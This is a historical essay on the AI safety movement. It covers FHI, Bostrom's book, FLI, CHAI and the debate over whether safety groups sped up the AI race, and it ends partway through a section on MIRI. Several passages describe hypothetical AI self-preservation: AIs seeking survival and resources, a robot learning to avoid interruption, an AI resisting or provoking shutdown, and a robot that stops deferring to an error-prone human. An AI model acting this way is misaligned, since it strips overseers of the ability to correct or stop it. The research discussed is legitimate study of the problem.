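James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, made FHI possible when he gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005. A small part of the gift paid for Bostrom and a few researchers for three years. Asterisk reports that Bostrom looked for clever people willing to work on subjects with no established method, and that he spared them from teaching. At first they worked mostly on the ethics of enhancing human bodies and minds, partly with European Union money. AI was one of several subjects at their 2008 conference on global catastrophes, where Yudkowsky spoke.

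The institute's aims stayed broad, and its staff kept rewording them. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) reports that they settled on "improving the future of humanity" at a strategy meeting in 2011. Three years later, they wondered whether to add that they were also trying to understand it.

FHI's place in a university gave the subject a standing that the Singularity Institute could not. With only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, FHI produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007. But FHI did some of that work to satisfy funders. Up to 2016, about a fifth of FHI's money came from the reinsurer Amlin, which wanted to know whether insurers relying on the same catastrophe models might all go wrong together. Sandberg calls this work useful but not a natural fit.

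CSER began as a sister organisation to FHI, and FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became CSER's first executive director. One of its founders, the astronomer Martin Rees, had been very sceptical of the Singularity. He was concerned for a different reason, telling the South China Morning Post that the main threats to human existence now came from people rather than nature. Someone can share that view and worry about engineered viruses, for example, while thinking the Singularity far-fetched.

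One advantage of studying every risk was that FHI's researchers could compare AI with other dangers, which a group devoted to AI has little reason to do. FHI's move towards AI after 2010 therefore looks like fairly weak evidence that AI deserved the attention, weak because Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence since the 1990s and had chosen the staff.

### Bostrom's "Superintelligence"

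In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risks in general. The chapter on AI kept growing until it became the whole book, which he published in 2014 as *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*.

Two of its main claims have names that researchers still use. The orthogonality thesis is that greater intelligence does not bring better goals, the conclusion that had turned Yudkowsky against his original plan. Instrumental convergence means that AIs with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival, because these help with almost any goal. Bostrom's famous example is an AI that turns the Earth into a paperclip factory because its only goal is to make paperclips.

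Burden et al. explain that telling the AI to make exactly one million paperclips and then stop may not solve the problem, because the AI can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly. Counting again always makes success slightly more likely, so the AI may turn the planet into equipment for counting paperclips. The example assumes an AI that pursues one goal without limit. Commenters had attacked the same assumption in Yudkowsky's 2008 essay.

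Readers of LessWrong already knew much of this, but most other people did not, and they were more likely to listen to an Oxford professor than to a self-taught blogger. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI the following year, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject.

The book's timing also helped. From 2012, researchers made rapid progress with deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Burden et al. credit both the book and this progress with attracting researchers and money to AI safety. Nobody can say how much each contributed, but a book about superintelligence was surely easier to take seriously once computers had started to do surprising things.

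One of the best-known objections came from Eric Drexler, who had joined FHI in 2011. In 2019 he argued that developers could get most of the benefits of superintelligence from a large collection of AI services, without building a single agent with goals of its own. This was close to Karnofsky's case for tools. Sandberg thinks Drexler anticipated many later developments. Drexler was right that businesses would want AI services, but they have also wanted agents.

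### "Robust and beneficial"

FLI's founders included two cosmologists, Tegmark and Aguirre, and a researcher who worked at DeepMind, Krakovna. In January 2015, less than a year after the founding, they brought leading AI researchers to San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a private conference on the future of AI. FLI and Tallinn paid for the conference, according to *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015). The participants included Musk and all three founders of DeepMind. Bostrom spoke about research on superintelligence, and his colleague Michael Osborne spoke about the automation of jobs.

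Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) explains that the organisers kept journalists out and barred anyone from sharing a speaker's remarks without permission, so that people would talk frankly. This probably mattered a good deal, because ten years earlier a computer scientist who worried aloud about superintelligence risked looking like a crank. Most of the AI researchers at the San Juan conference guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060, according to Futurism's *What is AI?*. Safety research might itself take decades, so they could see the case for starting soon without agreeing on a date.

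On 11 January, Galef (2015) announced the resulting open letter in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The signers called for research to make AI not just more capable but also "robust and beneficial". A robust system keeps working properly when something unexpected happens, and a beneficial one is worth having when it works. The letter did not mention extinction. Its signers hoped to gain the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls", and the accompanying list of research topics included unemployment and inequality.

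*Letter to the Editor* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015) lists signatories ranging from senior academics to DeepMind's founders. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the end of 2015, and the total on the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) later passed 11,000.

The wording was excellent for recruiting researchers. An engineer could work on robustness without having any opinion about the Singularity or admitting that their own field might kill everyone. The wording also makes the signatures poor evidence of what the signers feared, because hardly any AI researcher would object to making AI robust and beneficial.

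Musk then gave FLI $10 million for research, about twenty times what the Singularity Institute spent in 2011. In the first round, 37 projects shared $7 million, and FHI's researchers received $1.8 million. Academics who had thought the subject disreputable could now get grants for it.

They still had to persuade sceptical colleagues that AI safety was real science. Sandberg recalls that FHI's staff responded by publishing at ordinary AI conferences. In 2016, for example, Stuart Armstrong and DeepMind's Laurent Orseau studied robots that learn from rewards and that people sometimes have to interrupt. In their example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or get a larger reward for fetching boxes from outside. Whenever it rains, someone switches the robot off and carries it in. The robot may learn that going out brings less reward and stay indoors, even though its owner only wanted to keep it dry.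 Armstrong and Orseau worked out how to stop the interruptions from distorting what such a robot learns. The paper was motivated by the worry that an AI might resist correction, but readers could follow it without being told about superintelligence.

### What the Asilomar Principles said about racing

FLI held its next big conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, and the participants agreed on 23 principles for AI. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reports that several thousand AI researchers signed them and that other groups produced over a dozen further sets of principles. The signers of the Asilomar principles included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of deep learning.

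The principles were bolder than the letter. One required strict safety measures for AI that improves itself, and another reserved superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organisation. The fifth, "Race Avoidance", was that teams developing AI should cooperate actively to avoid cutting corners on safety standards.

The principle did not remove the temptation that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled in 2013. A promise to cooperate removes it only if the teams can check on each other or would lose something by breaking the promise. The Asilomar signers specified no safety standards, inspections or penalties, and did not ask anyone to slow down. Still, thousands of AI researchers had publicly agreed that racing could make AI less safe, which few people outside the Singularity Institute and FHI had been saying in 2010.

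### Changing the definition of AI

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, wanted his colleagues to do more than add safety to their work. On its website, CHAI describes AI research as the design of machines that are likely to achieve their objectives. But a machine with the wrong objective does more harm as it gets better at achieving it. Russell therefore wanted researchers to build machines whose behaviour provably benefits people, instead of machines that can achieve arbitrary objectives.

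Yudkowsky had thought of Friendliness as a small amount of extra work. Russell saw it as part of building good AI, since a machine that achieves the wrong thing is bad AI. This idea appeals to companies in a race because it suggests that they don't have to choose between safety and success. It holds less well for faults that customers don't notice, since a product can sell and please its users for years before it does anything terrible.

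Russell told Popular Science that letting designers specify a robot's values "would probably be a disaster", and that robots should learn them by watching people. CHAI's researchers described this learning as a game between a person and a machine. Both score points for satisfying the person's preferences, but only the person knows them, so the machine has to learn them.

CHAI's researchers applied the same approach to a problem that had troubled MIRI and FHI, which was how to give an AI an off switch. An AI with a fixed goal will resist being switched off if it places too little value on it, and will try to provoke people into pressing the switch if it places too much. In 2017 the researchers showed that uncertainty about what people want can give an AI a reason to let them decide whether to switch it off.

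Suppose a robot is thinking of booking a holiday for its owner. It sees a 60 per cent chance that she would like the holiday, worth +10 to her, and a 40 per cent chance that she would hate it, worth −10. It has three choices:

- Book at once. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Propose the holiday and let her switch it off if she objects. It then goes ahead only when she would like the result, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

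The robot does best by leaving her in charge, because she knows something that it does not. But if the robot is already certain that she would like the holiday, asking her gains nothing. She may also answer wrongly. If she does so a fraction *e* of the time, asking is worth 6 − 10*e*. Once she is wrong more than 40 per cent of the time, this falls below 2, and the robot does better to ignore her. A superintelligence might conclude that everyone is wrong too often to be worth asking. Yudkowsky's 2001 design had much the same problem.

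Developers now train AI models partly on people's judgements of their answers. Asterisk credits Jan Leike, who had spent time at FHI, with helping to create the method. But nobody can prove that the resulting models are beneficial, and CHAI's interests have widened. The topics for its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) begin with provably beneficial AI and also include guardrails for language models, governance and ethics.

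According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for human-compatible AI* (2016), the foundation gave CHAI its first $5,555,550 largely to help establish AI safety as a field. It was also FHI's biggest funder and a major donor to MIRI. Tallinn, who had matched gifts to the Singularity Institute, co-founded CSER and FLI, and FLI became a sponsor of CHAI. In 2017 Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley all had centres working on the risks of advanced AI, but a small circle of donors who were already convinced of those risks had paid for much of this work, so the centres were not evidence that three universities had independently reached the same view.

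### Why FHI closed

In 2018 Open Philanthropy granted FHI £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute. FHI never managed to spend a large part of it. The institute was at its largest just before the pandemic, with around 40 staff. The faculty froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020, and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

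FHI's staff blamed the faculty. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down* quotes their closing statement, which mentions "increasing administrative headwinds", and Bostrom called the closure "death by bureaucracy". The staff had a joke unit of effort, "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails. They had needed that many to get one small grant into their account after the funder and the university had both approved it.

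The university said much less. According to Asterisk, it stated that it regularly considers how best to organise its research, had decided after doing so to close FHI, and recognised the institute's important contribution. Bostrom says officials told him they did not have the capacity to manage the institute.

Some of FHI's own people thought it had brought trouble on itself. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 and wrote in his resignation letter that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg admits that FHI did not invest enough in those relations. By then most of its researchers were not philosophers, and it had outgrown the faculty supposed to supervise it.

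A scandal in January 2023 made things worse. Bostrom published, with an apology, a 1996 email to the Extropians' list in which he had written that black people were more stupid than white people and had used a racial slur. The university suspended him while it investigated, and in August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. Bostrom says that officials denied any connection between the email and the closure. The email did not start the trouble, because the freeze came more than two years earlier, but the suspension barred him from contacting his colleagues for months when they badly needed a director.

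FHI's closure is weak evidence that Oxford had rejected the subject. The Global Priorities Institute, which worked on similarly large questions in a more conventional academic style, outlasted FHI in the same faculty. FHI's largest team had already left in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

### From "beneficial" to "human"

FLI did not answer to a university faculty, and from 2021 it had cryptocurrency worth about $665 million at the time. It now describes itself as the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, although MIRI is fourteen years older. In 2015 its founders were asking AI researchers to do more research. FLI organised a letter calling for a pause in 2023 and a statement against superintelligence in 2025, and it now campaigns among the general public for a "human future".

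In March 2026 FLI organised the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose supporters want humans to stay in charge of AI and AI to serve people rather than replace them. They call for a ban on superintelligence until it is proven safe, compulsory safety tests for consumer products, and criminal liability for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. More than a million people had signed it by September. The early supporters included Bengio, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the American Federation of Teachers. At a conference in New Orleans the same year, FLI brought together religious leaders and technologists to discuss how to "keep the future human".

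FLI had campaigned before. It was behind a July 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, which 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed, by Belfield's count. But in 2015 FLI treated the companies building general AI as partners, while in 2026 it was asking for laws that could send their executives to prison.

Like "robust and beneficial", "pro-human" is a phrase people can support for very different reasons. That breadth brought Beck and Nader onto the same list, but it is also a weakness, because a teacher who signs to protect her job may want quite different laws from a researcher who signs to prevent extinction.

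## Did these organisations help to start the companies that now race?

People who feared that advanced AI might wipe out humanity founded three of the companies that FLI now wants the law to restrain: DeepMind in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Through the safety groups, DeepMind got an introduction to its first big investor, OpenAI's founders got much of their case for worrying about AI, and Anthropic got many of its early staff and much of its first money. It is harder to tell whether companies would be racing today without that help, and the evidence supports a weaker claim than the movement's fiercest critics make.

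### DeepMind

Shane Legg knew the Singularity Institute's ideas well before he helped to found DeepMind. He posted on the SL4 mailing list, and in 2011, a year after the company started, he told LessWrong readers that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, the philosopher Émile Torres quotes the remark and accuses the safety movement of starting the race it warns about.

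Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Few investors in 2010 cared about any kind of AI. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at that year's Singularity Summit. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* describes Hassabis trying to control his nerves as he began a talk on ways to build AGI.

DeepMind's first major investors were Peter Thiel, the Institute's most important donor, and his venture capital firm. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) report in *Ego, fear and money* that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Hassabis told them that he had spent a year preparing for the meeting, which took place at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco house, and that he planned to start with chess because he knew Thiel loved the game. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million), though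 Torres gives the sum as $1.85 million. Either figure is at least seven times what Thiel gave the Institute in the year to February 2011.

The Institute gave Hassabis access to an investor who was used to hearing about superintelligence, as very few investors were in 2010. He already had his ambition by then, since he had spent a year preparing to ask for money and knew what he wanted it for.

The founders believed that their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. Suleyman told Metz and colleagues that he saw no contradiction in this, since the goal was to "mitigate the downsides" of AI, not to stop it. Yudkowsky's plan of January 2000 had rested on similar reasoning, except that he and his colleagues were to build the AI.

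Jaan Tallinn invested in DeepMind too, though he says his fund joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology safe. He gave up on independence once large companies began to bid for AI researchers. He and his co-founders would sell only on the conditions that nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board would oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused these conditions, so they sold to Google for $650 million.

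### OpenAI

Hassabis also helped to alarm Elon Musk, who would later fund a rival. Around 2012, over lunch at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, Musk told Hassabis that he wanted to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there. Musk had not thought of that and was speechless, according to Metz and colleagues. He invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology, but stopped being an investor when Google bought the company.

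By 2015 Musk and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. According to a comment on *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*, each also met Bostrom at least once that year. Altman wrote on his blog that year that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he thought almost definitely nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first. The Tech Emails Files reproduces his question about starting a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he sent a five-part plan for a laboratory that would build the first general AI, let individuals use it, and treat safety as "a first-class requirement". Musk replied, "Agree on all." The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk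 v. Altman* (2026) includes the plan among the exhibits from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

The founders feared DeepMind as well as AI. In November 2015 Musk suggested calling the new laboratory "Freemind", to contrast it with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Three months later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In 2017 his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever reminded him that he feared Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship", and said they feared this too.

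Bill Hibbard had worried in 2003 about who would own powerful AI, and Yudkowsky had told him there was nothing to fight over. OpenAI's founders shared both Hibbard's worry and Yudkowsky's fear of losing control, but they chose to spread AI as widely as possible, a remedy neither man had proposed. In January 2016 a correspondent sent Musk a link to an essay by Scott Alexander and warned him that giving everyone the technology might be very dangerous. Sutskever accurately summarised the essay's argument that if a hard takeoff is possible and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, openness helps any unscrupulous person with enough hardware. Musk agreed with Sutskever's conclusion that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to AGI, though sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime.

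In court in April 2026, Musk said that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, insulted him, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. Musk testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Page, he said, replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived, then called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk also told the jury AI "could kill us all".

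The dates do not fit this story very well. Musk agreed to Altman's plan in June 2015, and Metz and colleagues place his quarrel with Page at Musk's birthday party that July. The quarrel may have made Musk keener to pay for the laboratory, but Altman had already proposed it. Metz and colleagues spoke to two of the party's guests, so Musk and Page almost certainly argued. The claim that Page said human extinction would be fine rests on Musk's word.

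Musk had other motives too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes evidence that he and Altman agreed in 2015 to develop AI more safely than the profit-driven Google and Facebook. But OpenAI has published an email from that November in which Musk questioned the non-profit structure and suggested an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it. In 2017 he demanded initial control of a planned for-profit version, and Brockman and Sutskever objected that this would let him become a dictator. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that AI must be kept from anyone trying to make money from it, and later acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, is for-profit. The jury found that he had sued too late, so it never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had abandoned the founding mission (Michigan Public,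 2026).

On 3 February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He added that Yudkowsky had interested "many of us" in AGI, had helped DeepMind to get funding, and "was critical in the decision to start openai" (reproduced in Smoking Robot 2023). Altman was in a position to know, but he was probably also teasing a man who had spent months attacking AI companies. Even Torres, who agrees with the tweet, thinks Altman was partly trolling. Neither of the 2015 emails in which Altman proposed the laboratory mentions Yudkowsky, whose ideas may have reached the founders mostly through Bostrom's book.

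Open Philanthropy, the movement's biggest funder, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, more than a year after the laboratory was founded. That September, Musk's aide Shivon Zilis told Musk that, according to Altman, Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky was "irked" by plans for a for-profit company and might offer more money if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. This account is third-hand, but it suggests that Open Philanthropy cared about OpenAI's structure.

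### Anthropic

Anthropic has the closest ties to the movement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had joined Tallinn and Karnofsky's phone call about the Singularity Institute in 2011. He also had links to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of whom came to think that AI was the answer. (Critics and journalists often treat effective altruists and LessWrong's readers as one group, and the two do overlap a good deal.)

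Amodei led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. He thought OpenAI's $1 billion deal with Microsoft in 2019 was making the laboratory too commercial. Five people told Metz and colleagues that he and other researchers asked the board to push Altman out. The board did not, and Amodei and the other researchers left. In 2021 a group of about fifteen people started Anthropic, intending to build AI under very tight controls.

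They justified building it by arguing that somebody would do so anyway, and that it was better for some of the leading developers to care about safety. They also argued that researchers need the most capable models to study problems that appear only in such models. Their third argument was that a careful company that does well commercially can push its competitors to copy its precautions, which Amodei calls a "race to the top".

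All of this depends on staying near the front of AI development, which is extremely expensive. Amodei's group had left OpenAI partly over a deal with a large technology company. Two years after founding Anthropic, they had accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google.

Tallinn led Anthropic's initial funding round of $124 million and, according to Torres, contributed $25 million himself. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a large donor to effective altruist causes, also invested. Tallinn thinks the founders could easily have raised as much from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms, but did not want investors who would press them for profits. Wei Dai, whose remark about cryptographers Karnofsky had quoted against the Institute, declined a chance to invest. He did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans, and he worried that owning a stake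 would bias him in its favour.

### The charge

Torres argues that no group has done more to speed up AGI than the people who say it will kill everyone. In Salon, Torres compares them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then says that the only way to avoid drowning is to make him captain. They popularised AGI when the idea was disreputable, ran the conferences where people who would later try to build it met, and then funded or founded the companies. Tallinn co-founded FLI, whose 2023 letter called for a pause, but he had already invested in DeepMind and Anthropic. Musk signed the letter and announced xAI four months later.

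OpenAI's founders also started it because they did not trust Google and DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders started it because they did not trust OpenAI. People who think that AGI is coming whatever they do, and that they would handle it better than the leading developers, have a reason to start another company. Others can then think the same about them. The founders may all have been sincere, but each new company added a competitor.

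In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj also complains about effective altruists' research. Amodei and Paul Christiano, both early effective altruists, helped to invent the method of training AI models on people's judgements of their answers, which they meant to make AI safer. It also turned language models, which until then had mostly continued whatever text they were given, into assistants that people would pay for. A few effective altruists also worked out early that a language model improves by a predictable amount as its makers add data and computing power. That made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one.

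He compares the people worried about AI with Leo Szilard, the physicist who saw in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could produce a bomb. Szilard at first kept his findings quiet and urged his colleagues to do the same. He pressed the American government to build a bomb only when he thought the Germans were already trying. In henryaj's account, the people worried about AI skipped the stage of keeping quiet, at a time when it was not obvious that anybody else wanted to spend millions on language models. He comes from the effective altruism movement himself, and he admits that all this might have happened anyway.

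### What the charge has to show

A safety group's link to a company sped up the race only if it changed what somebody did and nobody else was about to supply the same thing. Suppose there was an even chance that DeepMind would have needed two more years to find an investor without Yudkowsky's introduction. The introduction would then have brought DeepMind forward by one year on average, but it would have brought the race forward by less than that unless every other developer was waiting for DeepMind.

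In the table, a link is "documented" if papers from the time or several people's accounts support it, "attested" if it rests on the word of one person with a stake in the matter, and "inferred" if it is only a reasonable guess from the circumstances.

| Link | Grade | What might have happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel | Documented | Hassabis looks for another way to reach Thiel, or for another investor |
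| The Institute's ideas made Legg want to build AGI | Inferred | Unknown |
| Bostrom's book made Musk and Altman more worried | They praised the book (documented); its effect is inferred | Musk has still heard the warning from Hassabis |
| Fear of Google and DeepMind led to OpenAI | Documented | Musk and Altman have much less reason to start a laboratory |
| Yudkowsky was critical to the decision to start OpenAI | Attested by Altman | The founders still have Bostrom's book |
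| Concern about safety led Amodei's group to leave OpenAI | Documented, alongside a dispute over leadership | They stay, or leave for ordinary commercial reasons |
| Tallinn's investment got Anthropic started | He invested (documented); that it was needed is inferred | Venture capitalists pay, by Tallinn's account |

The introduction to Thiel is probably the most important of these, because money for AGI was scarce in 2010. It may also have had effects well beyond DeepMind, since fear of DeepMind was one of the main reasons OpenAI was founded, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. By 2021, when Tallinn invested in Anthropic, money was much easier to find. He has an obvious interest in saying that his investment made little difference, but other people who left OpenAI also had no trouble raising funds.

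### Would there have been a race anyway?

The most common reply is that better chips and deep learning would have started a race with or without the safety movement. The best evidence for this is the auction to hire Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two of his students. In the autumn of 2012 they trained a neural network to recognise objects far more accurately than anyone expected, and the Chinese company Baidu offered them $12 million to join it. Hinton then invited bids, and Metz and colleagues describe how Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind competed until Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million and chose Google. DeepMind, the only bidder with ties to the safety groups, dropped out early. The auction is also evidence against henryaj's suggestion that American companies may have provoked China into racing, because a Chinese company made the first offer.

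These bidders were competing for people who could make computers recognise cats and cars. That was still some way from a race to build AGI, which took a further decision to spend enormous sums on language models. The charge is better supported for that decision. Microsoft was about to give OpenAI a supercomputer with ten thousand specialised chips, and Amodei wanted all of them for one model. According to the journalist Karen Hao, quoted by henryaj, many of OpenAI's researchers doubted that this would work, and some wanted to go more gradually. Bill Gates was still sceptical in 2022. He told Altman that he would change his mind when a model could pass an advanced school biology exam, and five months later GPT-4 got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right.

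If well-informed people doubted the method that late, the few who believed in it early probably caused it to be developed sooner. But they could not have kept it to themselves for long. Google hurried out its own chatbot after ChatGPT appeared, and a similar success by anyone else would presumably have made competitors hurry too. So I think Torres is quite likely right that DeepMind might not have started when it did without the Summit. Torres also finds a stronger claim plausible, that there would be no AGI race at all today without the people who feared it. For that to be true, every large technology company would have had to overlook the method for years, and there is little evidence that they would have.

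### Would other developers have been worse?

*The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* takes this reply furthest by imagining a history in which Yudkowsky never talked to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and nobody founded DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Image recognition still takes off in 2012. Cloud companies later sell small language models as dull office software, and for years nobody tries making them much bigger. When somebody does, chips have improved so much that a model the size of GPT-4 costs a few million dollars instead of a hundred million. Progress is then very fast, and by 2027 companies are using extremely capable models internally with almost nobody working on safety.

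The author says that "none of this is evidence", and also concedes a good deal to the critics, since AI arrives later in the story. But the author challenges the assumption that people would have used the extra years to make AI safe, because few would have tried without a safety movement.

But the movement could have existed without founding companies. Its members could have done their research, warned governments and refused to fund or join any developer, as Wei Dai did with Anthropic. That is the history henryaj seems to wish for, and imagining a world without the movement has no bearing on it. Had members taken this course, the world might have had both the extra years and the researchers to use them, though the researchers would have had less access to the best models.

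In the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, early competitors can add far more danger than later ones. When enmity is at its maximum, *µ* is 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, adding a second team raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50 per cent, while adding a sixth raises it only from 80 to 83 per cent. The harm done by founding OpenAI therefore depends on how many serious competitors there would have been without it. Defenders of the companies would answer that the model treats all teams alike, and that founders who fear a disaster will be more careful than others.

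There is some evidence that the founders were serious about safety. DeepMind's founders turned down a better offer to get the conditions they wanted. In October 2015 Altman proposed a safety board for OpenAI that would hold a "second key" to the release of anything dangerous. Anthropic had its chatbot, Claude, in a private preview before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but did not rush to release it to the public. The founders gave something up for these precautions, but the precautions did little to slow other developers, and OpenAI still released ChatGPT.

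Even firm proof that the movement's money sped up AI would not show whether it made AI more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe reverses once the number of companies passes a certain threshold.

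### Did MIRI want any of this?

MIRI did not found or endorse these companies. On a podcast in 2023, Yudkowsky described weeping alone one night after OpenAI was founded, at the thought that this was "what humanity will elect to do". *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) places this alongside a tweet Altman posted in the same month as the podcast.

His despair is reasonable evidence that MIRI did not approve of the race, but it matters less to whether MIRI helped to cause it, because people often help to bring about things they hate. In 2010 the Institute still hoped to build superhuman AI, and it had Hassabis and Legg speak at a conference meant to interest people in the subject.

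Yudkowsky's policy of winning over other developers assumed that people who came to believe in superhuman AI would also accept his account of how to make it safe. The belief in superhuman AI turned out to be much easier to pass on. It gave ambitious people a reason to start building at once, whereas his theory of Friendliness was unfinished and he kept declaring it obsolete.

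## Why did MIRI turn from solving the problem to asking for a halt?

From 2013 MIRI tried to develop the theory that Yudkowsky had never finished. Its researchers, most of them mathematicians, wanted to understand, before anyone built AGI, how a reliable AI would reason and make decisions. MIRI ran workshops and paid for groups elsewhere to run their own. *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* quotes the first agenda's argument that theoretical work done then could make it easier to design aligned superhuman systems later.

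In MIRI's *2018 Update*, its executive director, Nate Soares, called the aim of its research "deconfusion", which means making people able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. The researchers did not expect their theorems to tell anyone how to build a safe AI. Soares gave the example of infinity. At ten he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Later mathematicians worked out clearer concepts, which Soares had learnt by the age of twenty. He thought that people who talked about "aiming" a powerful AI at a goal were still roughly as confused as mathematicians had been about infinity in 1700.

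### Betting on the digits of pi

MIRI's best-known result of the period is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016. It addresses a gap in ordinary probability theory, which assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The theory can represent uncertainty about a coin toss, but not about the millionth digit of pi. Because that digit follows from the definition of pi, the theory gives each possible answer a probability of either 0 or 1, even if the reasoner has not had time to calculate it. An AI has the same difficulty when it inspects a program, such as a new version of itself, because the code determines what the program will do, but the AI may not be able to work it all out in advance.

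Garrabrant and colleagues imagined a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if true and nothing if false, and its price is the probability the reasoner gives the statement. The traders are reasonably fast programs that look for patterns in the prices. The reasoner's probabilities are good if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

As far as anyone can tell, each of the ten digits appears equally often in pi, so about one in ten of the statements "the millionth digit of pi is a 7", "the ten-millionth digit is a 7" and so on should be true. If the reasoner prices every statement at 50 cents, a trader can sell one share in each. The trader has to pay out $1 on about one share in ten, so the average profit is 40 cents a share. If the price is 5 cents, the trader buys instead and makes an average of 5 cents a share. Neither strategy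 works at 10 cents, so the price has to settle there long before the reasoner can calculate the digits. Once it calculates a digit, the price of the statement about it goes to $1 or zero.

The 2016 paper proved that a program can set prices in this way for every statement in a mathematical language at once, though far too slowly for practical use. Soares said he was excited by the progress rather than by any one theorem. Somebody had now written down a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody could have done a few years earlier.

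The result was meant to help with safety indirectly. MIRI wanted to know how an AI could trust a more intelligent successor whose decisions it could not predict in detail, a problem it named Vingean reflection after Vernor Vinge. An AI that improves itself needs some way of doing this if its goals are to survive. But a reasoner with excellent probabilities can still want anything at all, and MIRI's scores for its own progress, in MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), suggest that it advanced least on the problems closest to an AI's goals. A score of 1 means limited progress and 5 means sizable progress:

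| Problem | 2015 | 2016 | Forecast for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about unproved mathematics and about a world that contains the reasoner | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| How an AI should make decisions | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trusting a more intelligent successor | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Keeping an AI correctable when its makers have blundered | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Giving an AI the intended values | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Perhaps the reasoning problems had to come first. But that order of work made sense only if there was plenty of time.

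### Less time, and more secrecy

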